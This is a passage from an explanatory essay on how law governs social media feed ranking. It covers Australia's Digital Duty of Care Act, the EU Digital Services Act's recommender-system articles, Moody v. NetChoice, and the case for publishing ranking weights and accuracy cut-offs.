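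Letting users choose their feeds protects other people much less than it protects the users themselves. Suppose that 5 per cent of Facebook's users chose a feed that halved what they saw from untrustworthy sources. If they were typical users, total exposure to those sources would fall by 2.5 per cent. But in 2020 nearly 80 per cent of content from such sources went to 23 per cent of accounts. If everyone who switched came from the other 77 per cent, total exposure would fall by only about 0.65 per cent. The people whose feeds contain the most falsehoods may be the least interested in changing them, and others affected by those falsehoods cannot make that choice for them.

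Australia wrote user choice into law when Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The government expects the duty to take effect after 12 months. Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), a government press release, platforms must notify users and let them choose whether recommended posts or posts from the friends and creators they follow open by default. In the release, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says that this gives control to people and not to government.

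This does not make a chronological feed the default, although some accounts call it an "off switch" for the algorithm. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts' posts appear, but not their order. A platform could apparently rank those posts by predicted engagement too, unless the detailed rules, which communications minister Anika Wells has yet to make, forbid it. Rintoul's *Social media laws* reports that Wells has also said the algorithm will not be an "opt-in" default. People who ignore the notification may therefore keep getting recommendations.

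The choice leaves the source of posts to personal preference and does not address the ranking objective. One researcher quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* proposed also limiting the objectives that ranking systems may be given. In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) welcome the duty of care but object to treating algorithms as bad in themselves. The experiments on Facebook and X support their caution, since switching to a chronological feed did not make Facebook's feed more reliable or reverse the effects of X's algorithm.

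The rest of the Australian law goes further into platform design, requiring companies to deal with foreseeable risks of serious harm, such as a feed that keeps steering a teenager towards posts encouraging eating disorders. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition argued that such penalties could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought the September draft was unlikely to cover risks to elections or democracy in practice, because it defined safety narrowly. The duty might therefore not apply to a false post about a polling date.

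### Setting rules through law

Elected lawmakers have an advantage over both companies and users because people who never open the app can vote for them. But they have less technical knowledge than the companies, and they work slowly, while engineers change ranking weights often. They are also the worst choice to decide which claims are true, because a government has an interest in hiding claims that embarrass it. Laws can avoid that danger by regulating how companies make their decisions without ruling on individual claims.

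The first article of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), sets the aim of a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that protects fundamental rights. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year the systemic risks their services create, including harm to public health, elections and civic debate, and how their recommender systems contribute. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, which can include changing the ranking.

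Companies must also protect freedom of expression, so they cannot comply simply by demoting everything doubtful. Of the three legal systems compared here, the EU's comes closest to treating a ranking objective as a value choice, because it makes companies answer for the objective's effects on society, including on people who do not use the platform. EU law does not set how many wrong demotions are acceptable for each falsehood stopped. The company decides that first, and auditors and regulators can challenge its decision.

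Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A compliance guide, *Recommender systems*, lists chronological and random feeds as acceptable, but also feeds ranked by overall popularity. A feed of the most-liked posts in the country could therefore comply even though it ranks posts by engagement.

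American law leaves much less room to regulate ranking. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate and rank posts. The Texas law barred them from demoting, labelling or removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Five justices also said the Texas law was unlikely to survive as applied to feeds such as Facebook's. They reasoned that a company exercises editorial control, which the First Amendment protects, when it ranks posts by its own standards. Their examples included preferring content the company considers trustworthy and suppressing content it considers deceptive.

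The ruling therefore supports a platform's legal right to rank by accuracy, whatever the moral objections, but it also makes it hard for a state to require such ranking. Texas said it wanted to correct the platforms' mix of viewpoints, and the Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of balance. *In NetChoice cases Supreme Court labels a surprisingly narrow class*, from the American privacy group EPIC, stresses that a law with a different and valid purpose might still be allowed.

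The Court left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed when the company applies no standards of its own. The majority said it was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown*. A company that insists its formula only reflects what users do therefore weakens its claim that the feed is its own expression. Such a formula still embeds values, but choosing to favour some goods over others does not necessarily express a message that the First Amendment protects.

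Few real feeds would raise the point in isolation, because platforms also apply their own rules. A court would have to decide whether to consider the formula and the rules together or separately. EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that the Court examined only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

### What publishing the weights adds

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" in plain language. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* says that these must include the most significant criteria for what the user sees. Companies must also explain why some parameters matter more than others. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10* says that they need not list every parameter or publish the numbers.

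The exact weights can make a large difference. The statement that replies count for much more than likes was true of both versions of Twitter's 2023 weights, yet switching between them alone reversed the order of posts A and B in the earlier example. Someone who knows the weights can calculate such trade-offs, notice when the company changes a weight, and ask it to defend a particular figure.

Publication has drawbacks and limits. People who know the weights can exploit them, as some Facebook users did with their full-stop comments. The weights alone also do not show how a feed affects people. Researchers need data for that, and *Regulating high-reach AI* describes how platforms' terms of service have hampered independent work. Under Article 40 of the European law, approved researchers can request data from very large platforms. A company can also disclose an objective in full and keep pursuing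 it, and Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, are sceptical of relying mainly on transparency.

The most revealing number about how a platform ranks by accuracy would be the probability of falsehood at which it demotes a post. A cut-off of 0.9 would imply that the company considers a wrong demotion nine times as bad as a missed falsehood, and a cut-off of 0.1 would imply the reverse. X's published weights do not include this number. Publishing it might help people write posts that stay just below the cut-off. Showing it only to auditors and approved researchers would reduce that risk, but users whose posts the company demotes would have to trust the auditors.
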